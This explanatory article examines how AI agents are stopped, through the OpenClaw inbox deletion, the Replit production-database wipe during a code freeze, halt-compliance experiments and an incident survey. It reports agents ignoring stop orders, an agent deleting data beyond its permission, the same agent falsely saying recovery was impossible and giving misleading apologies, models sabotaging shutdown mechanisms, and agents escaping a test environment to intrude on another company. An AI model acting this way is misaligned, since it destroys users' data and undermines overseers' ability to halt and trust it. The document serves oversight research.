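OpenClaw had a working stop command. PC Gamer (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* both report that, according to other users, a message containing only "stop" would have ended the run, but Yue never sent that word alone. In a release numbered for the day after her post, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that abort a run. The help page OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three of her orders.

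The phrase still has to be the whole message. If someone writes "stop, you're deleting my email", OpenClaw would apparently treat it like any other message and, by default, pass it to the model as guidance at its next turn. A person watching their inbox disappear is unlikely to remember which phrases count, so a stop button would be safer.

We can't tell from the screenshot whether the model read Yue's orders and continued, or received them only after a long command had finished.

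### A database that was already empty

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent several days in July 2025 building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent also had a file of written rules against making any changes without his explicit permission. The agent then ran a database command, `npm run db:push`. Fortune (2025) reports that the live database lost data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

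Nothing in these accounts suggests that Lemkin saw the command before it ran, and by the time he discovered the deletion, it was too late to stop it. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* reports that the agent told him the system had worked at his last login "but now the database appears empty". In *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, Athrappully (2025) quotes Lemkin as saying that he "caught it when our batch processing failed" and he pushed for an explanation.

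Lemkin had reasons to stop the agent earlier. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that by the previous day he was already complaining of rogue changes, overwritten code and fake data. Cutting off the agent's access to the live data then would have prevented the loss, but Lemkin didn't know it had this access. SaaStr explains on its own site that the team never imagined that the test version and the live app shared a single database, so the earlier violations would have looked like a nuisance rather than a danger to live records.

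The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data, but Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that covered database changes (The Stack, 2025). Lemkin tried it and it worked (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data*, 2025).

When Lemkin asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had "panicked". A model writes such an explanation afterward, and the explanation may have little to do with what led to the command.

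### Asking for a pause and enforcing one

Yue's instruction and Lemkin's freeze were requested pauses, which are only text that the model may or may not follow. In a forced pause, the software holds the action back whether or not the model follows instructions.

Huang observes that neither interface treated the user's limit as durable. That describes Yue's case well, and her agent later saved the rule in a memory file that survives compaction. But Lemkin's rule was already in a file, and SaaStr counts eleven further warnings in capital letters, so a more durable request would probably not have saved his database.

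On 20 July, Lemkin wrote that there was no way to enforce a code freeze in apps like Replit. Seconds later, according to The Register, the agent broke the freeze again.

Replit responded by separating the test database from the live one. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database. Changes to the structure of the test database reach the live one only when the user publishes the app. The publishing screen flags changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves. People can still approve a bad change, but the prompt is rare and warns them before any data is lost.

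Replit's chief executive also promised a planning mode that lets users discuss work with the agent without changing any code. SaaStr welcomed the mode but objected that it wouldn't truly enforce a code freeze.

OpenClaw apparently offered a forced pause when Yue lost her emails. Its release notes from that week mention a mode that requires approval for any command not on an approved list. They also describe a fix for nested commands that could bypass this approval. A forced pause can therefore fail too, but programmers can then find and fix the fault.

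### Halts delivered in the middle of a task

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) tested whether agents obey an order to stop once they have started working. Each agent had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest programs, then write a summary. After its first or second command, it received a notice to stop, issue no further commands and report what it had done.

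The experiment either added the notice to the output of the agent's last command, as a server might, or inserted the same text into the conversation as a message. The first test used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. A second test, in which the notice appeared only in the command output, compared GPT-4o mini with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Models | Where the halt appeared | Stopped | Mentioned the halt |
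|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Conversation | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-4o mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Command output | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

In the first test, the agents ran about 2.5 more commands after the stop order, which was most of the remaining work. When the order was sent in the conversation, they typically finished the task and then mentioned that someone had asked them to stop. A reply that acknowledges a stop order is therefore poor evidence that the agent obeyed it.

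An agent has good reason to distrust a halt notice in command output, because it could be a planted instruction. Munirathinam acknowledges that a malicious server could use the notice to manipulate an agent. An agent that obeyed every such notice would be easy to sabotage. That risk doesn't excuse ignoring a halt in the conversation, where a real user's order would appear.

Munirathinam then enforced the halt with a small program. It read the result of every action and, if it found the notice, ended the run before the model got another turn. On a simulated task with six models, the program stopped all 120 runs. When the same models only received the request, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs (23%). Gemini accounted for 20 of those 28, and the other five models stopped in 8 of their 100 runs. The program ended none of the 60 runs that contained no halt.

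The 120 out of 120 result shows that the program worked. It doesn't measure how models behave, because a model cannot affect whether the program ends the run. The result also covers only actions that pass through the program, so any process the agent has started elsewhere continues.

The experiment is weaker evidence of how often agents would ignore a halt in real work. The server check was short and only read information, so finishing it did no harm. A model might react differently if it were deleting emails. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may be better or worse at stopping. But the gap between Gemini and GPT-4o mini on the same task was too large to be due to chance, so a firm would have to test the model it uses.

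Agents more often obeyed an order not to start. Four models withdrew in 66 of 80 attempts (82.5%) after seeing a login notice to stay out. When a milder notice allowed them to proceed but was meant for the operator, the same models carried on in all 80 attempts and never passed the warning on.

Munirathinam also cites a 2025 study by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. One model did so in up to 97% of trials, despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. A stop mechanism should therefore be somewhere the agent can't change it.

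### How much happens before a stop takes effect

Even an agent that obeys immediately will do some damage between its first wrong step and the stop:

steps completed = (time to notice + time to decide + time to deliver + time to take effect) / time per step

Suppose an agent deletes 20 emails per step and each step takes five seconds. The user glances at their phone 30 seconds after the first deletion.

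| Stage | Time taken | Time since deletions began | Emails deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user notices | 30 s | 30 s | 120 |
| The user decides to stop the agent | 15 s | 45 s | 180 |
| The user types and sends the order | 10 s | 55 s | 220 |
| The current step ends and the agent stops | 5 s | 60 s | 240 |

The agent has completed 12 steps. If it ignores the stop order, the user might spend two more minutes sending messages and 45 seconds reaching the computer and ending the program. By then the agent would have completed 44 steps and deleted 880 emails.

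A stop button that takes one second instead of ten would save about 36 emails. An alert that lets the user notice after five seconds instead of 30 would save 100. Requiring approval before the first deletion would save all of them if the user refused. Delays also matter more with faster agents, because an agent that works twice as fast does twice as much before it stops.

The calculation fails when a single command does all the damage. Lemkin's database was probably deleted before anyone could have reacted, even with the command on the screen. In *PASTABench*'s terms, described earlier, the window for a timely stop closed when the command ran.

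A loop causes a similar problem. If an agent starts a command that keeps deleting emails until none are left, a stop that works between steps won't take effect until the loop ends. OpenClaw's help page gives a separate instruction for ending background processes. The user has to ask the agent to run it, so stopping again depends partly on the agent's cooperation.

### What was missing in 1,213 incidents

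Perez looked for the same problem in a much larger set of about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. Two language models from different laboratories coded the incidents independently, following a protocol that Perez had fixed in advance. Of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis, about 970 (roughly 80%) were coded as having no stop.

When it had been possible to stop the system but nobody did, the models also coded what was missing. For informational, economic and societal harms, it was mostly the legal or institutional authority to stop the system, and for physical harms and for agents, mostly the technical means.

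The two incidents above fit the result for agents. Yue and Lemkin had the authority to stop their agents without anyone's approval. But Yue had no control on her phone that worked with the words she used, and Lemkin had no way to enforce a freeze, so a law that gave them more authority wouldn't have helped.

The 80% isn't the rate at which people fail to stop an AI system, because a collection of harmful incidents leaves out the cases where somebody stopped the system before it did harm. Some incidents also end too quickly for anyone to stop them. A report might not mention a stop that did happen, and a model that reads only the report would then probably code the incident as having no stop.

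Using two models from different laboratories guards against the quirks of either one, but both can still make the same mistakes, especially if they read the same incomplete reports. The finding about what was missing is less certain than the 80% figure because it depends on judging what would have happened if someone had tried to stop the system. Perez notes that the answer varies with the kind of harm and system, so a firm would need to look at its own agents' controls before applying the overall pattern to them.

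### After the agent has stopped

Ending a program quickly can leave the work in an unsafe state. In the staff survey case, suppose the operator stops the agent just after step seven, when it has shared the spreadsheet but not sent the email. Eighteen managers can still open the file until somebody withdraws their access.

Under Munirathinam's proposed standard, an agent that receives a halt may complete only the smallest step needed to leave things safe, and must then briefly explain what it did and return control to the operator. An agent can't do this under an enforced stop, because the model gets no further turn. The surrounding software therefore has to provide the safe state, for example by saving restorable versions as the agent works. Replit's *Data recovery* describes such restore points for both the test and live databases.

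The software should also keep the record of what happened. Lemkin's agent wrongly claimed that recovery was impossible, and SaaStr says this claim nearly prevented the recovery. According to Athrappully, an apology the agent wrote at Lemkin's request also contained half-truths. A log of the commands that ran and the data they changed would have been more reliable than the agent's account.

Without a good record, people may stop the damage but not its source. Perez describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

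After an agent stops, somebody has to decide whether it may resume. Perez surveyed forty legal and policy instruments on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None of the forty fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what people must preserve afterwards or when the system may run again.

A case from June 2026 illustrates conditions for resuming after a stop. Anthropic withdrew two models from all users after a US government order that cited a way to bypass their safeguards. Access returned in stages, and the public model became available worldwide again only after Anthropic trained a classifier to block that method.

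A user can apply the same principle to a single agent by resuming it only after a change that would prevent the failure from happening again. Yue's agent promised not to repeat its mistake, but a promise alone changes nothing. Lemkin resumed work with Replit's agent on 19 July, the day after he reported the deletion, although he still had no way to enforce a freeze. The agent broke the next freeze a day later.
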